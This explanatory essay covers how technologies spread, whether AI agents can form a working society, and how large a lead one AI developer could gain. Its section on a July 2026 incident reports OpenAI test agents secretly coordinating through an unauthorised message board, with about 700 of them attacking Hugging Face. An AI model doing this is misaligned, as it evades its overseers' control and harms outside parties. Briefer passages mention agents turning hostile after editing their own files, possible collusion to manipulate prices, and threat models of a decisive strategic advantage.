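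Steam spread slowly because water wheels remained cheaper for many uses. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) puts the cost of a year's steam power in a textile mill at about £20 per horsepower in both 1800 and 1830. The price fell to £8 by 1870, after better boilers made high-pressure engines worthwhile. Even then, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, and farms used hardly any.

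At its peak, between 1850 and 1870, steam added 0.38 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker, more than half of it through railways. Information technology added 0.68 points a year in the United States between 1974 and 1990, even though economists at the time complained that they saw computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. It added 1.79 points a year between 1996 and 2001. Computers therefore raised productivity quickly by the standard of steam, and the date at which a technology has a "clear effect" depends on how much people expected of it.

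### Why electric motors needed new factories

Before electricity, one steam engine or water wheel usually drove a whole factory. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how this engine or wheel turned metal shafts hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

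The first electric motors in factories replaced only the steam engine. In some textile mills, one large motor drove more than a thousand looms through the old shafts and belts. Steam was often still cheaper for factories that needed a lot of power. David (1990) found that motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899.

Factory owners later gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually gave each machine one. Without the shafts, they could use lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order the work required, and alter one department without stopping the others. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, found that manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after growing less than 1% a year for about three decades. Growth sped up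 in 13 of 14 industry groups.

The long wait was mostly due to cost. The newsletter Faster, Please! quotes David's explanation that replacing factories that still worked was unprofitable. Suppose a product costs $100 to make in an old factory that is already paid for, and $110 in a new electric one ($80 in running costs plus $30 for the building). The owner keeps the old factory. A new company has to pay for a building either way, so it chooses electricity at $110 over the older technology at $130. The existing owner will rebuild only when the electric factory's running cost falls below $70.

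American factory owners got cheaper electricity after about 1914, as larger power stations and regional networks spread. Wages relative to prices were also 50–70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier, which gave owners more reason to save labour. Electricity therefore explains only part of the growth in factory productivity in the 1920s.

### Faster arrival, uneven use

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) estimated how long 25 technologies took to reach countries around the world after their invention. They inferred each arrival date from the shape of the country's adoption curve, which rises steeply at first and then flattens.

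| Technology | Year of invention | Average years to reach a country |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanised cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |

The last few figures are probably too low. The researchers used a data set published in 2009, so a country that took 40 years to get the internet could not appear in it. They also kept only the 65% of estimates that were plausible and precise. But newer work also finds that lags have shortened. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) puts the average lag at 50 years before 1950 and 15 years after 2000.

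ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022, according to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. It could spread that quickly because people already had phones, computers and internet connections. Technologies that need new equipment or official approval are still slow to spread. A genetically modified crop takes an average of 16.5 years to get from discovery to approval, and solar panels took more than half a century to gain a significant share of the market.

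A country can also have a technology for decades and use it very little. Comin and Mestieri found that non-Western countries used the technologies they had adopted about half as intensively as Western countries did, after allowing for differences in income. This gap was wider for newer inventions, and it accounts for the two groups' growing difference in income during the twentieth century.

Mobile phones were an exception to this pattern. *How Intensively Are New Technologies Used?* (Menéndez, Fink and Raffo, 2026) estimates that developing economies use 4G networks 35% more intensively than advanced ones, after adjusting for later adoption. People could skip landlines, and in Kenya they also used their phones to send money. AI services don't need new wires to each building either, so they could spread more like mobile phones than like electricity. However, a bank or ministry that wants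 to use AI for its main work has to change far more than someone buying a phone.

### Governments that changed within a generation

Governments have sometimes remade themselves much faster than electricity changed factories. Japan is the best-known case. In 1853, American warships arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, and demanded that Japan open its ports. Treaties soon limited the tariffs Japan could charge and exempted foreigners from its courts. In 1868, a group of samurai overthrew the shogun's government in the name of the Meiji emperor, and they rebuilt the state over the next two decades.

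| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1871 | The government replaces the lords' domains with prefectures |
| 1872 | It orders elementary schooling for all and opens the first railway |
| 1873 | It introduces conscription and a national land tax paid in money |
| 1876 | It ends the samurai's hereditary stipends |
| 1889 | It issues a constitution, and a parliament meets the following year |

Foreign threats explain much of the urgency. Japan's leaders had seen Britain defeat China in the Opium War and feared Japan would be next. They also knew Western governments would not give up the treaties until Japan had laws and courts those governments recognised. But China faced similar threats and reformed much more slowly. Japan's old government had lost a civil war, which left its opponents free to abolish institutions that an established ruler would have tried to save.

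Japan's leaders saved years of experiment by copying from abroad. Between 1871 and 1873, many of the most senior toured the United States and Europe to study how other countries worked. Japan modelled its navy on Britain's and its army first on France's and then on Prussia's, and it drew heavily on Prussian ideas for its constitution. Foreign engineers helped build its first railway.

Daily life took longer to change. In 1873, only about 28% of elementary-age children were enrolled in school, and the figure did not pass 90% until the early 1900s. About two-thirds of Japanese workers still farmed in 1900. New institutions had taken control of the country within about 20 years, well before most production moved to them.

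The United States changed its labour market even faster, with no foreign threat to its government. More than a million Europeans a year had immigrated in the decade before 1914. The First World War stopped most of this immigration, and Congress restricted it permanently in the early 1920s. David and Wright argue that employers who had relied on a constant supply of new workers now had to pay more, hire more carefully and keep people longer. State regulators also took over the supervision of electricity companies from towns, which made regional networks easier to build. Factories copied Henry Ford's assembly line because he openly explained how it worked.

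Both cases show that institutions can change within 10 to 20 years if an outside shock makes the old arrangement too damaging to keep. But they are not typical, because historians remember the reforms that succeeded. In both, people also decided what to copy and ran the new institutions themselves.

### AI by the same measures

ChatGPT has spread faster than any of the older technologies. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 400 million in February 2025 and 1.2 billion in autumn 2026, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The latest figure is about one person in seven worldwide, four years after ChatGPT's release. More than 100 million people pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

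These numbers are a better measure of how many people use ChatGPT than of how much they use it. Someone who asks one question a week counts the same as a programmer who relies on it all day. OpenAI also claims that ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that the company has not explained how it made the comparison.

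Firms are adopting AI more slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of businesses telling the US Census Bureau's regular survey that they use AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. The survey previously asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, so part of the jump from its older figures comes from the new wording. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would pass 50% around 2031, eight or nine years after ChatGPT's release. Electric motors took about 36 years to reach half of factory power. But this comparison makes AI adoption look faster, because a firm counts as a user even if AI only drafts its letters, while motors counted only if they drove machinery.

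The effect on profits is harder to see. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures are self-reported, and gains from AI could reach customers as lower prices without raising profits.

Programming provides the clearest measurements of how much extra work turns into extra products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. An earlier 2026 post on Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, similarly described recent productivity growth as decent but not amazing.

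AI is still a small part of the economy when measured by sales. Mediasat reports recent revenue of about $17 billion a quarter for Anthropic and $10 billion for OpenAI. Their combined revenue is roughly 0.1% of world output, though this figure leaves out other AI companies and any benefit to customers beyond the price they paid.

None of these figures covers governments, so we know least about adoption in the institutions that matter most for control.

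### Smith's threshold

Smith thinks national averages hide much quicker changes in individual trades, which he calls "a whole bunch of little local Singularities". In November 2026, he argued on Noahpinion that a technology does little for a trade until it becomes useful enough to adopt, after which productivity rises very rapidly and the change is soon over.

Part of his evidence comes from *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020), a study of American manufacturing between 1890 and 1940. Early power companies could not send electricity cheaply over long distances, so factories near hydroelectric plants got it first. The study compares industries that had always needed a lot of power with those that needed little, both within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant and further away. If cheap electricity raised productivity, the productivity gap between these industries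 should have widened more near the plants.

Electricity raised productivity near power plants as early as 1900. By 1920, being near a plant had raised productivity about 10% more in an industry that used a lot of power than in one that used little. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, the industries near the plants that used a lot of power also had more machinery, fewer skilled craftsmen and a wider range of jobs. Comparing industries without regard to location shows the familiar long delay before productivity rose.

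This is good evidence for Smith's main point. Electrification was slow nationally partly because cheap power reached different places at different times, and factories that had it did not need 40 years to reorganise. In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron also found that North Carolina manufacturers who electrified became more productive than those who did not, although better-run firms may have been more likely to electrify.

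The study gives weaker support for the word "singularity". A 10% difference by 1920 is useful but modest, and the main data come from censuses taken every ten years, which can't show whether a change took two years or nine.

Even if Smith is right about each trade, the whole economy could change quickly or slowly. Suppose productivity in every trade doubles within two years of passing its threshold. If the trades reach their thresholds evenly over 40 years, productivity across the economy doubles in 42 years, an average of 1.7% a year. If they all reach them within five years, it doubles in seven, or about 10% a year. (This ignores weak links, which would reduce the gains in the middle of the process.)

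Different organisations might find AI worth adopting at more similar times than they did electricity. A company can sell the same model at much the same price in Ohio and in Kenya, and one improvement can make it useful to accountants, programmers and translators at once. But hospitals would still reach that point well after advertising agencies because of liability and the consequences of mistakes.

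Programming is now the best place to test Smith's argument. Activity rose rapidly once coding agents were good enough, as he would expect, but releases rose much less. He could reply that AI has passed the threshold for writing code but not yet for making software people want. That may be true, but the argument can never be proved wrong if we identify thresholds only after productivity has jumped. Fiszbein and colleagues avoided this problem by predicting which factories would benefit from how much power their industries already used and how close they were to a power plant. A similar test for AI would use its cost and error rate to predict which trades should change next, then check whether they do.

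### A technology that can install itself

When factories adopted electric motors, people had to redesign the factory, hire electricians and persuade managers. AI systems can already do small parts of such work. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced personal agents called dots, which monitor a user's email and calendar and act without being asked. Each has its own computer in the cloud, can sign in to websites and can pay for things if the user confirms. They are on by default for companies with ChatGPT Enterprise, so installing them can take almost no effort.

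A bot that fills in web forms designed for people is like an electric motor that turned the old shafts in a factory built for steam. Redesigning the organisation so that it no longer needed the forms would bring larger gains, and AI might eventually do that redesign itself.

The history of electricity suggests how much time perfect advice might save. David notes that farsighted engineers had imagined the electric factory by about 1900, less than 20 years after the first motors. The surge in productivity came another 20 years later. Perfect advice in 1883 might therefore have removed the first half of the wait. Much of the remaining delay came about because power had yet to become cheaper and old factories still worked, which advice alone could not have changed.

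Offices face fewer physical obstacles to change than factories did. An insurance company, for example, could change how it handles claims without replacing its building. If AI can eventually reorganise office work, earlier technologies are therefore a poor guide to how quickly that work would change. They are a better guide for steelworks, power grids and hospitals, where equipment lasts for decades and mistakes can kill people.

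Rapid progress in AI could also give firms a reason to wait. A company that spends a year reorganising around one AI system may find that a better one needs a different arrangement. Cheap, reversible changes, such as giving every employee an AI assistant, would then spread first, while managers put off expensive ones until they knew what kind of system to design for.

Letting AI do the reorganising would also affect human control sooner than earlier technologies did. In the 1920s, engineers and managers understood their new factories because they had planned where the machines went. Managers who let AI plan and run their departments would lack that knowledge.

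## Whether AI systems can organise themselves into a working society

If AI planned and ran whole departments, many AI systems would have to work together. Besides capable members, a society needs shared conventions (such as which side of the road to drive on), a division of labour, enough trust for members to help others who may never return the favour, a memory that outlasts any individual, and ways to settle disputes. Researchers have tested AI agents on several of these needs separately, and in 2026 a social network for agents brought more than 100,000 of them together. None of these groups had to support itself, because people supplied the computers, the electricity and usually the rules.

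### How human groups keep what they know

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich built a mathematical model to explain why the isolated Tasmanians lost some of their tools. Learners in the model copy the most skilled person in their group. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better. If one copy in 50 is better, 500 learners will produce about ten improvements per generation, which the next generation can copy. Ten learners have an 82% chance of producing none, in which case the group's best technique gets slightly worse when the expert dies. Below some critical size, a group loses skills faster than it improves them.

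Many other models link population size to the growth of culture, according to *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, but they may share the same weaknesses. Bentley and O'Brien suspect that Henrich's result depends on his assumptions about how skill varies within a group and how reliably learners pick the best teacher, according to *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* notes that other researchers have found small populations that kept very complex technologies. Even the Tasmanian case is disputed, because the Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but still made more complex canoes, clothes and stone tools.

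*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which people made paper planes after learning from one, two or four earlier participants. Flight distances improved over the generations only when each person learned from one predecessor. Participants in the larger groups had better planes to copy but may have had too much to remember.

AI developers can copy a trained model exactly, so a group of AI systems needn't be large to keep its skills. But exact copying removes the accidental variation that produces improvements in Henrich's model. A million copies of one AI system would therefore be less inventive than a million different learners of the same ability, unless the copies had different experiences or instructions.

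### Agreeing on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether agents could form a convention without being asked to. They used 24 copies of the same language model and repeatedly paired two at random. Each agent picked a "name" from a list of ten letters. If the names matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent could see the results of its last five games, but its instructions didn't mention a wider group.

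With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using one name by about the 15th round. Groups of up to 200 agreed about as quickly. This was an easy problem because every agent gained from matching and none lost anything, whichever name won.

However, the winning name was not random. In a version with only two names, Q and M, agents based on the model Llama 3.1 chose M 51% of the time in their first game, which is close enough to half to be chance, but 56% of the time by the third. The change came from how they reacted to failure. After failing with M and then Q, agents went back to M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, they went back to Q only 45% of the time. A developer who tested only the agents' first choices would have missed the bias that later decided the group's convention.

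Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the rival name, to see how many it took to change an established convention. The threshold ranged from 2% of the group (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group had started with. In similar experiments with people, it was about 25%. If conventions among real AI agents were as fragile as the weakest ones in the AI experiments, someone who controlled a few agents could change how thousands of others behaved.

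### Trust between strangers

Unlike agreeing on a name, trusting another agent can mean giving something up. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied trust with a donation game. Twelve agents, all running on the same model, start with ten units each. In every round, half of them decide how much to give to a partner, who receives twice that amount. No two agents meet more than once, so generosity benefits the giver only if it earns a reputation that makes others generous in return. Agents finish with ten units each if nobody gives anything, and with an average of 30,720 if everyone always gives everything.

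After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived and six new ones replaced the rest. The new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times for each model, with ten generations per run. They then repeated it with agents able to punish a partner by giving up some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the partner's.

| Model | Average wealth over ten generations | Share of encounters with punishment, when allowed | Effect of allowing punishment |
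|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose in three of five runs | 0.06% | Wealth rose |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Rose in several runs, then collapsed | 14.29% | Wealth fell sharply |
| GPT-4o | Fell slightly in all five runs | 1.65% | Little change |

The three Claude groups that succeeded gave away 50–54% of their units on average in the first generation, while the two that failed gave 44% and 47%. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but small differences at the start may determine whether trust grows or collapses.

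The groups also accumulated rules. One first-generation Claude agent averaged three earlier donations, with a minimum and a maximum. By the tenth generation, a typical strategy gave the three donations different weights, penalised stingy partners and added a bonus in the last 14% of rounds. No agent could apply the bonus, because none knew how many rounds there would be. A group's inherited knowledge can evidently include useless rules, as human traditions do.

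Donors could see only a short chain of earlier donations. Vallinder and Hughes chose this limit partly because the models they had tried in informal tests couldn't use a full record. The paper-plane makers seem to have had similar trouble with too many examples. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the chain to a single donation, cooperation weakened among the Claude agents and disappeared among the Gemini agents.

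All three models are now out of date, so their ranking matters little. A bigger limitation is that every group ran on a single model, whereas agents from rival companies would have to deal with one another. Trust among agents can also be bad for people. Vallinder and Hughes point out that agents representing different firms might cooperate to manipulate prices.

### When more agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of work, including web browsing, financial analysis and software engineering. The study covered 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, and teams had the same computing budget as single agents.

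A team of agents with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts. Every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning task in which each step depended on earlier ones. A single agent can refer to everything it has seen, but team members have to compress their information into messages, which lose detail and use up part of the budget.

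Mistakes also spread through teams. By Kim and colleagues' measure, agents amplified errors 17.2 times when they worked independently and 4.4 times when a coordinator checked their work. Adding agents generally made results worse once a single agent could complete more than 45% of the tasks. This suggests that as models improve, they will need less help with work that currently takes a team, though companies would probably then give teams harder work. The 45% figure is only a rough guide, because Kim and colleagues' statistical model explains little more than a third of the variation in performance.

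Holding the budget fixed makes the comparison fair, but companies often add agents because they are willing to spend more. Each increase in spending may bring a smaller benefit. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that computing use per agent in web development was lowest with about eight agents. Larger teams used more computing per agent, and total use kept rising as teams grew.

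Better organisation might raise these limits. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, point out that social scientists have studied team size, hierarchy and specialisation for a century, but AI developers have used almost none of this research. They also describe an experiment on models that write out their reasoning before answering. These models had begun to argue with themselves from several points of view, although their training rewarded only correct answers. Encouraging this internal debate made them more accurate. A single model could therefore get some of the benefits of a team without sending messages.

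### Moltbook

Researchers have simulated whole communities of AI agents since 2023, when a Stanford team put 25 agents in a simulated town, where they formed relationships and organised events. In 2024, the start-up Altera ran larger groups in the video game Minecraft, where agents took up different jobs and voted on tax rules. The designers of such simulations give agents goals, memories and a social setting, so some of the agents' behaviour comes from the design.

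Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents only, opened to the public on 28 January 2026. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion based on crustaceans and written manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Then security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have.

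In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure how much of the agents' activity was directed by people. The software behind the agents wakes them at regular intervals, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. Li scored how irregularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Gaps of 3.5, 4 and 4.5 hours give a score of about 0.1. Gaps of six minutes, half an hour and 11.4 hours have the same average but give a score well over 1, which suggests that someone was telling the agent when to post.

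Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous. Another 54.8% scored above 1, and the rest were unclear. None of the six episodes that made Moltbook famous began with a clearly autonomous agent.

Posting times are only indirect evidence of autonomy, since a technical fault could make an autonomous agent post irregularly. Even an agent that posts regularly may not be very independent, because its owner writes the files that set its beliefs, personality and topics (*When Agents Talk*, 2026). Research summarised in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) found that agents mostly followed these files and took little notice of how others responded. Some could edit their own files, and a few changed personality or became hostile after doing so.

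In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of a community in 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. They found that 91.4% of authors never returned to discussions they had started. On the human forum Reddit, people take part in roughly 30–40% of their own discussions. Only 3.3% of Moltbook interactions were mutual, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. Almost two-thirds of comments neither supported nor challenged the post they answered, and open disagreement was nearly absent.

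The agents didn't specialise much either. Each had a profile describing its interests, but 97.9% never posted in a community that matched those interests. The voting system was meant to push bad content out of sight, but it hardly worked because agents almost never voted against anything. Passwords and descriptions of attacks stayed on the site.

Some of this emptiness came from the site's instructions. Each time an agent became active, it fetched a checklist from Moltbook and followed it. Strict limits changed behaviour immediately, but advice such as "stay on topic" had no effect until the site made it an explicit step. Zerhoudi and colleagues also describe the agents as having no memory between visits, although *When Agents Talk* says that owners could give agents a memory file. Agents with better memory and a reason to cooperate might have behaved very differently.

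Human conversation may also be the wrong standard for judging whether agents socialise. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found short chains of contact between agents, as in human networks, but little resembling human conversation. It considers the possibility that agents socialise in ways people wouldn't recognise. Supporting that idea would require showing that the agents had achieved something together that they could not have achieved separately.

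### Twelve hundred agents and one task

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks acted together, although OpenAI had meant each to work alone. They found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board, and some then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's figures, as given in *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a summary from Argentina's defence university (UNDEF), about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

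*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes coordinated work lasting several days. The account is independent but limited, because Greenblatt and the two other investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on a period the company had defined.

The incident shows that Moltbook was a poor test of whether agents can cooperate, because the agents there had no common goal. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had similar tasks and could use one another's results. A shared board can also keep what an agent has learned available after that agent stops running.

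But similar tasks also made cooperation easier. The agents didn't have to divide scarce goods among rivals or decide whose rights came first. The published totals don't show why about 500 of them stayed out of the attack. They may have refused or been busy with something else. The agents also worked together for only a week, while human institutions have to survive changes of membership and purpose over far longer periods.

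### Tools of human culture or members of a new society?

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which help people use what other people know, and argues that it is a mistake to see the models as agents. A market price, for example, summarises countless decisions about supply and demand without any buyer having to understand them. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is likewise drawing on letters that millions of others have written. Farrell and colleagues argue that an intelligent agent can learn about a changing world and set itself new goals, and that making language models bigger won't turn them into such agents.

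In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Cosma Shalizi write that the "singularity" began two centuries ago with the Industrial Revolution. They think AI could be as important as markets or bureaucracy and will interact with them in unpredictable ways.

This describes Moltbook well, since the agents mostly reproduced familiar kinds of human writing under instructions from people. It fits the July incident less well, because those agents acted on computers, responded to what happened and organised joint work that OpenAI had not intended. People had given them their original tasks, so they may not have been agents in Farrell and colleagues' full sense. But a group of AI systems can evidently coordinate, and do harm, without meeting that definition.

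James Evans, one of Farrell's co-authors in 2025, now expects an intelligence explosion that is "plural, social, and deeply entangled" with people. In their 2026 paper, he and two colleagues argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and law. A Sumerian scribe could record grain without understanding the whole economy his records supported. They expect billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents to form a similar system, more capable than any of its members. *From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026) also lists large groups of agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence.

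Evans and colleagues want people to build institutions for AI agents, because they don't expect good organisation to appear by itself. These institutions would have defined roles, as a court has a judge, lawyers and a jury regardless of who fills them. Some AI systems would check others, and people would hold some of the roles. The proposal addresses the need to settle disputes, which the experiments above tested at most by letting agents punish each other.

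Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think AI could become dangerous without going through this stage. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that once computers can do something, they usually soon do it on an enormous scale, and that copying would let AI do the same. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025. They put little weight on comparing that number with a human population, because a single copy could be much more or less capable than a person.

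Copying immediately produces many AI agents, but it doesn't organise them, as Kim and colleagues' planning results show. The July incident gives more support to Yudkowsky and Soares, because hundreds of agents began working together within a week. Copies with the same goal would also have less reason to cheat one another than human strangers do. However, GPT-4o's results in the donation game show that identical models don't automatically cooperate when each has its own score to maximise.

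Another argument is that AI could rely on existing factories and laboratories until it could replace them. The same reasoning applies to institutions. Money, contracts and courts already let strangers work together, and AI agents could use them on behalf of their owners. Machines could therefore come to do most of the work and make most of the decisions inside human institutions, without first creating a society of their own. They would need their own ways to enforce agreements and settle disputes only if people stopped maintaining those institutions or the machines stopped obeying them.

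## Whether one actor or many would lead, and what competition would select

AI agents inside human institutions would still work for somebody, so it matters how many owners the most capable systems have. A company or country that got ahead might have only a few months before its rivals built something similar. What it could do in those months would depend on how fast its systems were improving.

### What six months are worth

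If capability doubles at a steady rate, then

leader's advantage = 2^(lead / doubling time)

An actor with a six-month lead is 64 times (2⁶) as capable as its rival if capability doubles every month, but only about 1.4 times (2^0.5) as capable if it doubles every year.

| Doubling time | 4-month lead | 6-month lead | 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years (world output at recent rates) | 1.01× | 1.02× | 1.02× |
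| 1 year | 1.3× | 1.4× | 1.7× |
| 4.5 months | 1.9× | 2.5× | 4× |
| 1 month | 16× | 64× | 512× |

Capability here must be something we can count, such as the number of equally good automated researchers a company can run. Even then, having 64 times as many researchers would not make a country 64 times as powerful.

If progress accelerates, a six-month lead becomes a larger advantage over time. Suppose two companies follow the accelerating path in Chan and colleagues' worked example, one six months behind the other. The leader's software is about 2.6 times as good as the follower's when the follower starts, and about 50 times as good when the leader completes its ninth doubling.

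Copying would not necessarily prevent this. A follower that always gets the leader's methods six months late has about 70% of the leader's capability if capability doubles yearly, but less than 2% if it doubles monthly. To keep power evenly spread, copying would have to speed up as capability growth does.

### The gaps in 2026

Since 2023, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by four to 14 months on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with an average of seven. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed closed ones on this index by an average of four months since January 2026. Barry finds a longer gap in cybersecurity, where a lead might matter most, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

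Researchers disagree about whether trailing AI developers are catching up. The UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A US government centre judged one Chinese model to be eight months behind and the gap to be widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points to an independent index that shows a roughly constant gap. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

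Part of the disagreement comes from how people measure the lag. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that companies release models only every few weeks or months, so a follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. Suppose the leader scores 100 in January and 110 in July, and the follower scores 105 in October. The follower's lag is nine months if measured from the January model, three months if measured from the July model, and six months if measured from when a straight line between them reaches 105.

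Gaps in test scores are even harder to interpret, because a few points near the top of a test can represent a large difference in ability. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test, only 3% below the leading model's 83.4, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). However, only three of the 15 highest-scoring models were Chinese.

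None of these gaps is close to decisive at current speeds. Estimates of how long AI software takes to double in efficiency range from about 4.5 to nine months, so a seven-month lead would make the leader's software 1.7 to 2.9 times as efficient. If efficiency doubled every month, the same lead would make it 128 times as efficient. The public figures could also be misleading, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them.

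A country's lead also belongs to more than one organisation. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that China's main disadvantage is a shortage of advanced chips and memory, which its abundant electricity can't overcome. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, and none had a clear answer. This may be because a lead measured in months means little unless the doubling time is known.

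### Bostrom's single winner and Hanson's reply

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the speed of takeoff would largely determine whether one project or several would lead. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, one project will probably finish before the next begins. A takeoff lasting decades would have many projects under way at once, and the followers would have time to catch up by hiring, copying and spying. He calls a lead large enough for "complete world domination" a decisive strategic advantage.

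A country with a large lead might not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 but did not try to conquer the Soviet Union. Bostrom thought an AI might hesitate less, because human leaders worry about losing and about whether their own side will obey them, whereas copies of an AI could share one goal.

Hanson, who debated these questions with Yudkowsky in 2008 and later criticised Bostrom's book, expects growth to be much more widely shared. In his view, progress comes from many small improvements across the economy, and no single project has more than a few of them. Even the leader gains by buying what others make better, and its trading partners learn from what they buy from it. Farming and industry both began in small regions, but no early farming village or factory town took over the world.

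History supports Hanson, although the same formula shows why it might not repeat itself. Britain's economy doubled roughly every 35 years in the early nineteenth century, so a country that followed the same path 50 years later would have been behind by a factor of 2.7. If the doubling time were four months, a six-month lead would produce about the same gap.

AI could shorten the copying lag as well as the doubling time, because a thief can copy a trained model in hours, much faster than anyone could copy a steelworks. But a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks would become much rarer once AI did the research, because no employees would know the secrets and a foreign government could not place a human spy among AI systems in a data centre. The argument assumes that a company can secure its AI systems better than its staff,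 which OpenAI's agents gave reason to doubt in July 2026.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Davidson, describes how a country could gain Bostrom's decisive advantage without a war. While all countries grow at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Once machines can do the work, a bigger economy can build more workers and may therefore grow faster. Davidson uses the equation that Kremer applied to population, in which an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. If the world split into two blocs that didn't trade, with 60% and 40% of output, and the larger began by growing at 5% a year, the smaller would begin by growing at about 3.3%.

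| Years | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 18 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 19.8 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Most of the change comes at the end, when the larger bloc is growing by 50% a year or more. Its rivals would have well over a decade of warning in this example, though much less if growth started faster.

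Davidson accepts that trade changes the result. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or alliance would need more than half. He thinks the United States could get there, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (Eight times 25% is impossible, but multiplying the 1-to-3 ratio of American to other output by eight gives 8 to 3, or 73%.)

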